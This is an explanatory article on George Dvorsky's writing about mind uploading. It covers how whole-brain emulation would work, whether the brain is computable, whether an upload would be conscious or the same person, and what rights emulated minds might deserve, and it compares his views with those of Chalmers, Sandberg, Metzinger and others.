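# George Dvorsky on mind uploading, brain emulation ethics and personal identity

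## What has George Dvorsky written about mind uploading, and does he think it possible?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical moving or copying of a person's mind to a computer. Advocates usually expect to do this through whole-brain emulation, in which software uses a detailed scan of a particular brain to reproduce how that brain works. They call the resulting mind an upload. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, and the idea belongs as much to philosophy and science fiction as to neuroscience. It has also long been associated with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the limits of human biology.

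George Dvorsky, born in 1970, is a Canadian transhumanist, bioethicist and science journalist who has written about uploading for general readers since at least 2010. Most of that work appeared on io9, a science and science-fiction site that was later part of the technology site Gizmodo. The Space Show's guest biography, *George Dvorsky*, describes him as a senior staff reporter there. He also runs a blog, Sentient Developments, and helped found the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank whose board he has chaired. There he started a program on the rights of non-human persons, which seeks human-equivalent protections for highly intelligent animals. Both the program and his interest in uploads stem from his view that a person need not be human.

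Six texts carry most of what he has said on the subject:

- June 2010: Dvorsky's *When the Turing Test is not enough*, a talk at Harvard on the moral and legal standing of conscious machines.
- About 2012: Newitz and Dvorsky's *What will happen to humanity after we upload our brains?*, a written debate with the journalist Annalee Newitz.
- February to April 2013: io9's *You Might Never Upload Your Brain Into a Computer*, on eight obstacles to uploading.
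- Mid-2013: io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, on the ethics of brain emulation.
- By 10 January 2014: Dvorsky's *Why You Should Upload Yourself to a Supercomputer*, on the benefits.
- March 2020: Gizmodo's *How Humanity Could Last Forever*, on the long-term survival of the species.

Several of these articles no longer carry a date online, so their dates here are inferred from other people's pages. Scarlato's *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit* (2010) records Dvorsky speaking on 13 June 2010. The eight-obstacles article quotes a remark from February 2013, and Integral Options' *Countering Objections to Mind Uploading (and Refuting that Countering)* (2013) links to a reply dated 20 April. The SelfAwarePatterns post *Why You Should Upload Yourself to a Supercomputer* (2014), dated 10 January, discusses the article of the same name. The year of the debate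 with Newitz is the least certain.

### How an emulation would work

The most discussed route to uploading begins with a dead brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes how technicians would freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. Slicing is hard to avoid because the thinnest fibres are only hundreds of nanometres across, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a sceptical essay published on Soft Machines in about 2014. Resolving the finest connections requires an electron microscope, which works only on thin sections. Magnetic resonance imaging can image an intact brain, but its resolution is closer to a millimetre.

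The next step is to trace each fibre from slice to slice to reconstruct the wiring diagram, or connectome. Jones estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100,000 miles of axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signal. The neurons connect at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another.

A wiring diagram does nothing by itself, so the modellers must then give each cell equations that govern its activity. The classic ones, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, treat a patch of nerve membrane as an electrical circuit:

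C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current coming in from elsewhere. Each term of the sum is the current through one type of ion channel, whose conductance gₖ changes with the voltage. That current falls to zero when V equals Eₖ. Modeling synapses requires separate equations.

Jones's main objection is that a map of the brain's wiring does not supply the numbers such equations need, which differ from synapse to synapse and change as the brain processes information. He argues that a true simulation would have to model molecules, because proteins that change shape do the basic information processing in every living cell. A phone's processor can be emulated without modeling its atoms because its designers separated the digital logic from the underlying physics, but neurons evolved without any pressure to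 separate the two. The argument is serious, though it does not settle how much molecular detail an emulation needs. Some of that detail may average out before it affects what a person thinks or does, and nobody yet knows how much.

Finally, the brain model has to run inside a simulated body and a simulated world. In his mid-2013 io9 article, Dvorsky explains that the brain's purpose is to present a model of the world, and that it draws on the senses to do this. An emulated brain without a body or surroundings could not function properly.

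All this describes destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain. Chalmers also describes gradual and nondestructive uploading. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate its behaviour, take its place and move on to the next, until no biological neuron remained. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact, ideally by using noninvasive imaging fine enough to record the activity of individual synapses. Chalmers saw no such imaging technology on the horizon, and Jones doubts that anyone will build the tiny devices soon. Dvorsky does not commit to a method. In the supercomputer article, he mentions scanning and mapping, serial sectioning, brain imaging "or some unknown process".

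### Eight obstacles

In the second sentence of his 2013 article on obstacles to mind uploading, Dvorsky writes that uploading is possible. He then writes that certain concerns "could significantly limit or even prevent" it. The article has nonetheless misled people about his position. It circulated under two headlines, and the firmer one, "You'll Probably Never Upload Your Mind Into A Computer" (preserved in Goertzel's 2013 *Countering Objections to Mind Uploading*), is stronger than the text. Integral Options introduced the article as a case for why uploading will likely never happen.

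Before he reaches those concerns, Dvorsky dismisses several objections he considers weak. Some sceptics say that computers will lack the processing power or storage, or will be slow, unstable and prone to catastrophic failure. Dvorsky replies that none of these problems looks intractable given Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the prospect of computers on a vast scale. Others say that a mind cannot exist without a body, and he proposes giving the upload a simulated one.

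The reply about bodies is sound as far as it goes, since the objection shows only that an emulation needs more than a brain. The reply about computing power is weaker, because the power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must include, and Jones thinks no foreseeable advance in computing would make a molecular simulation possible. Faster chips would not supply the missing measurements either.

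Dvorsky does take eight obstacles seriously. The first is that the brain may not be computable. Four concern consciousness: we may never explain why experience exists, we may never explain how the brain combines the contents of experience into a single whole, mind may be a basic feature of matter, or mind may not be physical. The last three are that the research may be unethical, that nobody could be sure an upload had worked, and that uploads would be open to hacking and abuse.

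Of these obstacles, the first matters most to whether emulation is possible, because nobody can build a faithful emulation if the brain is not computable. Dualism is also relevant, since a scan of the brain would miss a mind that lay outside it, but Dvorsky himself calls that idea even more controversial than the others. Most of the worries about consciousness are compatible with a perfect working emulation and concern only whether it would feel anything. An ethical objection gives people a reason to stop, which they may ignore, and hacking would threaten uploads that already exist.

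### Is the brain computable?

Dvorsky relies for the first obstacle on the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of brain-machine interfaces. Nicolelis told a scientific meeting in Boston in February 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". He was answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted, according to Innovation Principles' *No singularity in sight ever* (2013), that people would download their thoughts and memories into computers. Dvorsky explains that the opposing view treats the brain as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules step by step. This view rests on a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that such a machine can simulate any physical process.

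Nicolelis reasons in the io9 article that the important features of consciousness arise from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. He compares the brain to the stock market, which he says nobody can predict "because you can't compute it".

The inference does not hold, because predicting a system and simulating it are different tasks. Take the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A calculator can carry it out, but each step doubles any error in the starting value on average. A discrepancy in the fifteenth decimal place therefore grows as large as the values themselves after about fifty steps, which makes the long-run course from a measured starting point unpredictable. Weather models have the same limitation, and they still produce realistic storms long after they have stopped matching the real ones. An upload would have to think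 and act as the original person might, but it would not need to reproduce the exact thoughts that the original brain would have gone on to have. The objection is stronger against someone who adopts Jones's stricter test, under which the simulation must accurately predict the individual's future behaviour.

Appealing to randomness does not fix the argument. Jones holds that molecular processing in the brain is thoroughly random, because water molecules constantly jostle the proteins that carry it out. He adds that a programmer would represent this randomness with a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm whose output looks random. He suggests, "only very tentatively", that uploading might be impossible in principle if the randomness is quantum in origin and unpredictable in a special sense proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

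Emulation would be impossible if no algorithm could reproduce the behaviour of some part of the brain. Chalmers writes that if a neuron's input and output "cannot even be computationally simulated", then no program can duplicate the brain's functional organisation. Nicolelis later moved toward a claim of this kind. Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* outlines a theory that the brain handles noncomputable, "Gödelian" information, named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. In The Mind of the Universe's *Miguel Nicolelis*, he grants that the brain computes, but says that its kind of computation is "not reducible to an algorithm". He also argues there that evolution took millions of random steps which no machine can simulate. That would count against producing a human brain by simulated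 evolution, but it has little force against copying one that already exists. The claim about noncomputable information would rule out emulation if true, but it still needs a physical process in neurons that provably cannot be computed, and Jones, a critic of uploading, sees no reason to look beyond known physics.

In 2013, Dvorsky reported Nicolelis's view without endorsing or answering it. He had been less patient with a similar view in his Harvard talk three years earlier. There he cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who also holds that consciousness involves something noncomputational, as a sign that people still believe in vitalism, the old idea that living things contain some special non-physical ingredient. He told the audience that there is "nothing mysterious about the brain".

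### Possible, but when?

Dvorsky leans the same way in his other writing. In mid-2013 he called it "only" a matter of time before scientists start to build brains inside computers. In *Why You Should Upload Yourself to a Supercomputer* he cites "many credible scientists, philosophers, and futurists" who see nothing inherently intractable about uploading, then argues himself that the brain is apparently a Turing machine that obeys the laws of physics, and that we will eventually be able to model it in non-biological material. His clearest cautions are in the same article, where he writes that uploading is "not a given" and that we are "still decades — if not centuries" away from it. John Smart, a futurist he interviewed, was bolder and thought people might scan their own living brains in the middle or later part of this century. By 2020 Dvorsky was describing digital existence as "highly speculative"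 and admitting in Gizmodo that we are "not yet entirely sure" the human mind can move to a digital form. He seems to think that brain emulation is very likely in the end, but that whether a person would survive it is an open question.

Brain mapping has advanced a lot since he gave that estimate. When Jones wrote, scientists had mapped the complete nervous system of only one animal, a worm with about 300 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the full wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. A year later a team from the Janelia Research Campus and Cambridge released a single map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium reported on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that held some 200,000 cells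 and 523 million synapses.

Simulation has advanced too, though less far. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly brain's wiring into a working model. Its simple neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The researchers gave every neuron the same basic properties and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a real fly start to feed. They also used the model to identify a circuit for cleaning the antennae. This is some evidence against Jones, because wiring plus a rough guess at the rest was enough to reproduce real behaviour. But those behaviours are short and reflex-like. The model does not learn, and it was never meant to capture the individual differences that an upload is supposed to preserve. The MICrONS researchers have a model that predicts how mouse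 neurons respond to new videos, but they trained it on recordings of a living brain rather than building it from the wiring.

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. The diagram of the male fly's nervous system, which has about 550 times as many neurons, followed 39 years later. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's nervous system, so at the same average rate a human wiring diagram would be some eighty years away. Progress has been much faster since 2020, so the wait may be much shorter, but this estimate doesn't include the time needed to measure how each synapse behaves.

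## Would an upload be conscious, and would it be the same person?

The seventh of eight obstacles to uploading that Dvorsky listed in io9 in 2013 is that nobody could be sure an upload had worked. His explanation combines two doubts. He writes that people can never really be sure they have created "a sentient copy of themselves", which is a doubt about whether the upload experiences anything. He then calls this the continuity of consciousness problem and explains it as the worry that "instead of moving our minds, we simply copied ourselves", which is a doubt about who the upload is. These doubts are separate because an upload might be fully conscious and still be somebody else.

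Dvorsky adds that reassurance from people who have already uploaded won't help. He is right that it can't settle whether an upload is conscious or whether it is the same person. An emulation with no experience would still report feeling fine, because it reproduces whatever the brain would have done. A conscious copy would sincerely report that it was the person who lay down in the scanner, because it would have that person's memories.

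### Looking past the Turing test

Dvorsky's fullest treatment of machine consciousness is his 2010 Harvard talk, which criticizes the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Dvorsky objects that the test is "purely behavioral," since a program can give the right answers without feeling anything, and people readily see minds where there are none. He says people may kick BigDog, a four-legged robot, as much as they like, because it has no "subjective core" that could suffer. He also objects that the test ignores how hard it is to describe awareness, so presumably a conscious machine could fail it.

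Dvorsky instead recommends what he calls cognitive functionalism. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. He treats it mainly as a research method. Scientists would identify the functions that produce awareness in the human brain and their neural correlates (the brain activity that accompanies experience), then look for counterparts in a machine. He started with two existing lists. The psychologist Bernard Baars's list of functions of consciousness includes decision-making and self-monitoring, and the engineer Igor Aleksander's 1995 list includes prediction, will and emotion.

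Looking inside the machine is an improvement, because two systems can give the same answers in quite different ways. But the functions on these lists are broad. A chess program makes decisions and an operating system monitors itself, so finding such functions in a machine shows little unless the list also specifies how the brain performs them. An upload avoids this difficulty because it copies the brain's organisation in detail.

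Neuroscientists find the correlates of consciousness by comparing brain activity with what people report about their experience. This research cannot show whether a silicon system with the same organisation would have any experience. Anyone who infers that an upload is conscious because it functions like a brain has already assumed functionalism.

### The objections of 2013

Four of the eight obstacles challenge that assumption. The best known is the hard problem of consciousness, a term Chalmers coined. Explaining how the brain focuses attention or recalls a memory is comparatively easy, because it means explaining how the brain performs a function. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with subjective experience, or phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers call the individual qualities of this experience qualia. One can at least imagine a philosophical zombie,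 a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing.

That nobody knows how silicon could produce experience is a weaker objection to uploading than it seems. Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce it either, so this is no reason to favour neurons over silicon.

The binding problem is the question of how a brain picks out separate objects in a scene yet presents them as one experience. Dvorsky notes that nobody knows how brains do this or whether a digital computer could. If binding is a kind of information processing, a faithful emulation would do it too. The problem counts against conscious uploads only if the unity of experience depends on some physical feature that digital computers lack. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Dvorsky thanks for helping with the article, believes it does.

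Panpsychism holds that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Dvorsky infers that it may depend on particular physical arrangements, in which case producing it on an ordinary computer could be as impossible as splitting a real atom inside a simulation. As Chalmers observes, a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really does compute. Dvorsky's comparison assumes that consciousness depends on material, as wetness does, rather than on organisation, as computing does, which is the point in dispute. He also wrongly describes substrate neutrality, the idea that consciousness does not depend on its material, as a central tenet of the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what machines can compute and does not address experience.

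Rejecting materialism does not rule out conscious uploads either. Chalmers, whom Dvorsky cites in support of panpsychism as well as the hard problem, is a kind of dualist who thinks that experience involves properties beyond the physical ones. He also thinks that any system with the right organisation has these properties, so a good enough emulation would have them. Only a dualism that puts the mind in a separate soul or spirit directly threatens uploading.

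Pearce's own objection, which he emailed to Dvorsky, is that an emulation could reproduce everything a mind does without reproducing its qualia. He compares this to someone who hears the moves of a chess game and can reproduce the game perfectly without knowing the texture of the pieces, or whether they had any, since the players may have been online. One weakness of the analogy is that the texture of chess pieces never affects the moves, whereas people talk about their experiences, and that talk is part of what a brain does. Pearce would have to say either that qualia don't influence what people say about them, or that an emulation without them would behave differently.

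Chalmers's main argument for conscious uploads addresses the same point. In a perfect gradual upload, each replacement part does exactly what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from a full mental life to none. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout. The argument is weaker against fading, because the person's reports would be the same whether or not experience faded and so are not evidence. Some blind patients with brain damage do insist that they can see, although their judgement is visibly impaired, which would not be true in a perfect upload.

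### Did Dvorsky change his mind?

In 2010 Dvorsky complained of lingering vitalism and of "defeatism" about machine consciousness. Three years later he compiled a list of objections that included the idea that consciousness lies outside knowable science, but this was less of a reversal than it seems. Headings such as "Panpsychism is true" are flat assertions, but the text beneath them discusses only possibilities, and including an objection implies little more than that he thought it worth answering. Within months he wrote in io9 that brain emulations will eventually have "subjective awareness", and in the supercomputer article he described the brain as apparently "substrate independent", both of which are claims a functionalist would make.

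In the 2013 list, Dvorsky states as his own view that "we can't measure for consciousness", and he concludes that uploading will always require a leap of faith. This is harder to reconcile with the talk, because the 2010 plan was meant to remove the need for such a leap. He may still have believed in functionalism while losing confidence that anyone could confirm it.

Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that experts do not know whether AI systems can be conscious, and will not know before people have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. Supporters of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, suggested in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few changes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at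 all. Of 582 AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. Schwitzgebel lists unity among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, and argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can show which of them are.

He is writing about AI in general, and uploads are in some ways an easier case. A perfect emulation would have the same workspace as the original brain, so theories that define consciousness by function should count it as conscious. The question remains open under biological theories and under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Schwitzgebel describes integrated information theory as liberal about machines, but its founder, Giulio Tononi, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next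 to nothing even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. If they are right, an upload would need hardware physically wired like a brain to be conscious.

### One scan, two people

Suppose uploads are conscious, and a woman named Maya has a nondestructive scan at noon. At one o'clock her upload wakes in a simulated room. Maya has spent the hour eating lunch. Which of them is the woman who walked into the clinic?

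On a bodily account, a person lasts as long as her living body or brain does. Maya is the one who had lunch, and the upload is a new person who remembers a childhood she didn't have. The philosopher Susan Schneider appeals to this intuition in Gizmodo's *Will We Ever Be Able to Upload a Mind*. She writes that it seems "magical" to suppose that the mind has moved to the computer if the patient is still lying on the table after the scan.

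On a psychological account, a person lasts as long as her memories, intentions and character continue, with each stage causing the next. The philosopher Eric Olson notes that many people take such a view for granted, and that it would make the person in the computer you. In Maya's case, two people qualify, because the upload remembers the morning as well as she does. But they cannot both be the Maya of noon, because they would then be the same person as each other, and only one of them remembers lunch. Some philosophers therefore add that a person survives as her closest continuer, which here is the woman with the original brain.

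On a branching account, there is no need to decide which continuation is the original person. Derek Parfit imagined surgeons moving the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. He argued that the patient would not be identical to either resulting person, but that what matters about survival would be preserved in both. Likewise, Maya at noon could look forward to both the lunch and the simulated room, although nobody would experience both. In the same Gizmodo article, Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg follows Parfit, holding that there is no fact about who the "real" continuation is.

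If the scan in the example instead destroys Maya's brain at noon, the upload still wakes at one exactly as before. Maya is dead on the bodily account but has survived on the psychological account. On the branching account, there is one branch instead of two, and the upload's relation to her is unchanged. The closest-continuer theory implies that the upload is now Maya, although it was not Maya in the original example. This is awkward because the upload is the same in both cases, and only the fate of a body in another room differs.

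Philosophers disagree about such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological account of personal identity and 17% a biological one. In the same survey, 38% leaned toward survival and 31% toward death when asked about a teleporter that destroys travellers and rebuilds them from new matter. A small majority leaned toward death and about a quarter toward survival when Chalmers and David Bourget asked about uploading in 2020.

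### Where does Dvorsky stand?

Dvorsky offers no worked-out theory of identity, though an early column, written for the IEET in May 2006, comes close. In it he defended an information-theoretic definition of death, on which people are permanently dead only when the information in their brains is too disorganised to recover. He applied this definition to uploading and to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and wrote that the information encoded in the brain "is the person". He repeated the idea in his 2007 glossary on Sentient Developments, where he wrote that nobody is irrevocably dead while that information "can be preserved and restored". First Things' *Terms Every “Intellectual” Should Know* quotes the entry.

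By this standard, Maya survives a destructive scan. Yet Dvorsky also writes in the same column that "we are our brains", which sounds like a bodily account of identity, and on that account she would not survive. He links the two claims through functionalism, but functionalism is a theory of what makes something a mind, not of what makes it the same mind as an earlier one.

The column also leaves out the possibility that the information exists twice. Suppose Maya has the nondestructive scan and dies at five past one. Her upload still has everything that was in her brain at noon. Taken literally, the definition implies that hardly anything has happened, even though Maya, who was enjoying her afternoon, is gone.

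His later remarks support different accounts of identity. The 2013 fear of having merely copied ourselves makes sense only if a perfect copy could fail to be the original, which he seems to deny in the 2006 column. Later in 2013, he wrote in io9 that emulations would need rules against "the enslaving of one's own copies". Nobody can enslave herself, so he must regard the copies as separate people. That view fits a bodily account and a branching account equally well, since on either account Maya and her upload are two people by one o'clock, whatever their relation to the Maya of noon.

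The supercomputer article is less useful as evidence. In it Dvorsky expects that we will "convert, or transfer" existing brains to digital ones, which suggests that the person would be transferred too. But most of the article's ideas about copies come from John Smart. He imagines either running his upload as an "advisor/twin", which would be someone else, or keeping it as a backup to start up when he leaves biological life, which is appealing because the backup would be him.

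Discussing backups in Gizmodo in 2020, Dvorsky wrote that the death of an emulation would be "tragic", but that "a reinstated copy or copies of that person could live on". His wording leaves open whether a copy would be the same person. If it would, it is hard to see what is tragic beyond the loss of some recent memories, but if the copy is someone else, it is not obvious why its existence should soften the death. The plural "copies" counts against strict identity, since several copies cannot all be one person.

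He is less guarded about travel. An "interstellar digital traveler" would cross space as a stream of data and arrive at a relay station, which implies that the same person leaves and arrives. But sending a file normally leaves the original in place, so the traveller would also still be at home unless someone deleted the original. His caveat that digital existence is speculative applies to travel too.

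A branching account of identity would fit most of these remarks. On this account, a backup can preserve much of what matters, and copies become separate people once their lives diverge. It also explains why losing one of them is still a loss. It does not fit the 2013 contrast between moving a mind and copying it, because for Parfit the right kind of copy is about as good as survival. Nothing suggests that Dvorsky had this account in mind, and he probably wrote each remark without checking it against the others.

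### Would it help to go slowly?

Chalmers gives two arguments about destructive uploading that reach opposite conclusions. The pessimistic argument starts with a nondestructive scan, where Maya's original brain survives and the upload is not Maya. Destroying that brain should not change who the upload is, so the upload is not Maya after a destructive scan either.

The optimistic argument begins with gradual uploading. If a circuit that does the same job replaces 1% of Maya's brain, she is surely still Maya. If this happens every month, then after a hundred months her brain is wholly artificial, but she has never stopped being herself. The process could instead take hours, minutes or seconds. If no particular speed separates life from death, she should also survive having her whole brain replaced at once.

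The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is Parfit's, that Maya survives as both people. The pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship may remain the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one by one, but not if they build a replica from scratch. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan, and he regards gradual uploading as the safest method.

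Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed of an upload makes no difference to personal identity. They first compare a destructive scan with a procedure in which a single switch makes a device beside each neuron take over its function. The scan seems worse because it moves the mind's functions across a room, but the devices also move them, by some 10 to 100 microns per neuron, which adds up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over the whole brain. They argue that any cutoff distance would be arbitrary, and so would any cutoff speed between instant and gradual replacement. Even a gradual replacement lasting 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Since they stipulate that every method ends in a physically identical artificial brain, they conclude that either all of the methods preserve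 the person or none does.

The sum of distances is a poor argument, because a thousand people who each take one step have not gone for a half-mile walk. The point about arbitrary cutoffs is better, but it relies on the assumption that only the end product matters. A forgery could match a painting atom for atom and still not be the canvas the artist touched, because a painting's identity depends on its history. Wiley and Koene reply that we should prefer the simpler theory, which does without a difference that leaves no physical trace in the finished brain. Even if they are right, someone who thinks a destructive scan is fatal could accept their reasoning and refuse gradual uploading as well.

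In 2014 the blog SelfAwarePatterns gave a simpler answer to Dvorsky's readers, many of whom had objected that an upload would only be a copy. It argued that the body constantly replaces the atoms in the brain, so each of us is already an altered copy of an earlier self, and "what persists is the pattern". This shows that a person need not keep the same matter, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that keeping the pattern is enough. Chalmers asks readers to imagine a twin who is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The twin has your pattern, but if someone killed you, you would not survive just because the twin did.

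The blogger concedes that an upload would lack the felt continuity that connects people to their past, and wonders whether exchanging memories with it would help. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) returns to the idea after the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak suggested that a direct link between brains might get around the problem. If engineers could connect Maya to her upload while both were awake, she might experience lunch and the simulated room together, and the later death of her body would be more like losing a part of herself. This raises the binding problem again, because the link would have to produce one experience rather than two people in very close communication, and nobody knows what that would take.

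## What does Dvorsky think we would owe to emulated minds?

If an upload can feel pain, it matters how people treat it, whether or not it is the person they scanned. Dvorsky has been more consistent on this point than on identity. In his 2010 talk and in both of his 2013 io9 articles, he argues that brain emulations will eventually have experiences. He thinks the first ones will probably be flawed and may suffer in ways nobody can detect, so laws to protect such minds should exist before the experiments begin.

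His example comes from the sixth of his eight obstacles, the ethical one. Suppose researchers put a mouse or a monkey under general anaesthetic, scan its brain and revive it in software. The animal feels nothing during the scan, but Dvorsky warns in io9 that the revived brain could be "completely mangled", leaving the animal in terrible anguish, and that the researchers would probably have no idea what it was experiencing. A real mouse in pain squeals and runs because its pain circuits connect to those that control its muscles. If the scan captured the pain circuits but garbled their connections to movement, the emulated mouse might be in pain without squealing or running.

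Existing rules on animal research would probably not cover this harm. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, notes that every British project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, and that applicants must weigh the harms against the benefits. A simulated mouse is not a living vertebrate, so the licence would presumably cover only the scan.

The crudest failed attempts to build a working brain would probably produce no mind at all, since suffering takes a good deal of working organisation. But researchers get closer with each attempt, so they will spend much of their time on near misses, which are the most likely to produce a damaged mind.

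Dvorsky's case for acting early rests on the history of animal rights. He told his Harvard audience that people have thousands of years of precedent for how they treat animals, and that these habits are hard to overturn. He feared that researchers who modelled or sliced the brains of great apes would create "pockets of awareness" in a state of terror. His case for acting early is supported by the fact that nobody yet depends on emulations as farmers depend on livestock, since a law is easier to pass before an industry exists to oppose it. But legislators would be writing rules for a technology whose details nobody knows.

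### Sandberg's caution and Metzinger's ban

Much of the mid-2013 io9 article reports a talk that Anders Sandberg, who trained as a computational neuroscientist, had just given at a congress in New York. Sandberg is the source of the presumption that an emulation may have the mental life of its original, the virtual painkillers, the questions about shutdown and storage, and the idea of time-rate rights. Dvorsky himself predicts that emulations will have subjective awareness, demands laws as well as ethics, and provides a list of rights.

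Sandberg set out his views more fully the next year in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the central passage, which recommends assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". Dvorsky reported this accurately, but his article lacks a qualification. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the rule applies only "absent countervailing evidence". For instance, if the electrical activity inside a simulated rat looked nothing like a real rat's, Sandberg would conclude that the simulation was not close enough to worry about.

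The rule would give an emulated animal only as much protection as its living counterpart has. Pinching the tail of an emulated rat would be as bad as pinching a real one, but an emulated fly would gain almost no protection, because laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to invertebrates.

Virtual painkillers would work by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain, which Sandberg thinks could be far more effective than any drug. They would not help with other kinds of suffering, such as the boredom Dvorsky says an animal might feel in a simulated world. They would also defeat the purpose of an experiment on pain.

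Bostrom suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine methods to cause less distress, for example by giving painkillers. Reduction may be harder in software, because a laboratory that has one emulated mouse can run a thousand for little more than the cost of the computing. Bostrom answers people who doubt that these measures are necessary with the case of two exterminators who have sealed a building and hear what may be knocking from inside. They would be reckless to start fumigating just because the sound might be the wind. The comparison is most persuasive when precautions are easy to take, and Bostrom applies it to those cases.

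The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go much further. In a 2003 passage that Dvorsky quotes, Metzinger says that no ethics committee would let scientists engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits in order to study them. He argues that the first conscious machines could be like those infants, but would have nobody to represent them on the committee. In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, with a process for gradually refining the ban as the evidence improves. The moratorium would stop the emulation projects that Dvorsky describes.

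Metzinger's comparison is weakest where it suggests that deficits bring suffering, since many disabled children are happy. The imagined project is appalling because scientists would create children as research material, and that objection would apply to emulations even if they felt fine. Dvorsky does not answer this objection. He writes that Sandberg is "totally on the right track", which implies that he would regulate the research rather than ban it. The best reason not to ban it may be that accurate virtual animals could eventually spare real ones.

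### From apes to uploads

In the Harvard talk, Dvorsky blamed two prejudices for the neglect of machine minds. Human exceptionalism is the belief that only humans deserve the moral consideration and rights they enjoy. Substrate chauvinism is the belief that a being made of chips matters less than a biological one. They are different mistakes, since a substrate chauvinist could still recognise elephants as persons. Dvorsky opposes the first when he campaigns for animals, and both when he defends uploads.

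Dvorsky thinks personhood depends on mental abilities. In the 2017 Gizmodo article *When Will Robots Deserve Human Rights?*, he listed the usual criteria: some minimal intelligence, self-control, a sense of past and future, concern for others and control over one's own existence. Campaigners cite similar abilities when they seek to protect great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins from confinement and experiments. If personhood depends on these abilities, a human upload that has them is also a person.

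The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make a related argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They hold that one being can deserve more consideration than another only if the two differ in some relevant way, and that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way. They add that we would probably owe such AIs more than we owe human strangers. In the case of simulated beings, their reason is that whoever runs the simulation has "godlike powers" and with them "the obligations of a god" (quoted in Chomanski, *Sims and Vulnerability*, 2022).

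Dvorsky's 2017 article includes two opponents of rights for machines. The lawyer Wesley J. Smith holds that no machine can ever have rights, however sophisticated, because it is not a living organism, which is substrate chauvinism in Dvorsky's sense. The neuroscientist Lori Marino doubts that robots deserve rights because she finds it plausible, though far from certain, that sentience depends on the movement of positive ions across cell membranes, which present computers lack. Chalmers replied that the evidence doesn't support this, and that even if such processing were essential, a computer might be able to reproduce its structure.

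Dvorsky's label, "substrate chauvinism," does not fit Marino well. She suspects that feeling anything requires a particular kind of matter. That is a factual question, and it doesn't imply that matter counts morally in itself. Someone can reject substrate chauvinism completely and still owe nothing to an upload that has no experiences.

### Which rights?

Dvorsky has published his list of rights more than once, and the items vary. He presented the 2013 version as the list from his Harvard talk, but it does not match the transcript. The transcript is rough, so some of the differences may come from the note-taker.

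| Right | 2010 talk | 2013 io9 list | 2017 Gizmodo list | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others switching the mind off |
| Against experiments | Yes | Yes | No | Researchers using it as a test subject |
| Against confinement | Yes | No | No | Others locking it into one system |
| To own its source code | Yes | No | No | A company holding the mind as property |
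| To access its source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others hiding from it how it works |
| Against manipulation of its source code | No | Yes | Yes | Others rewriting its memories or character |
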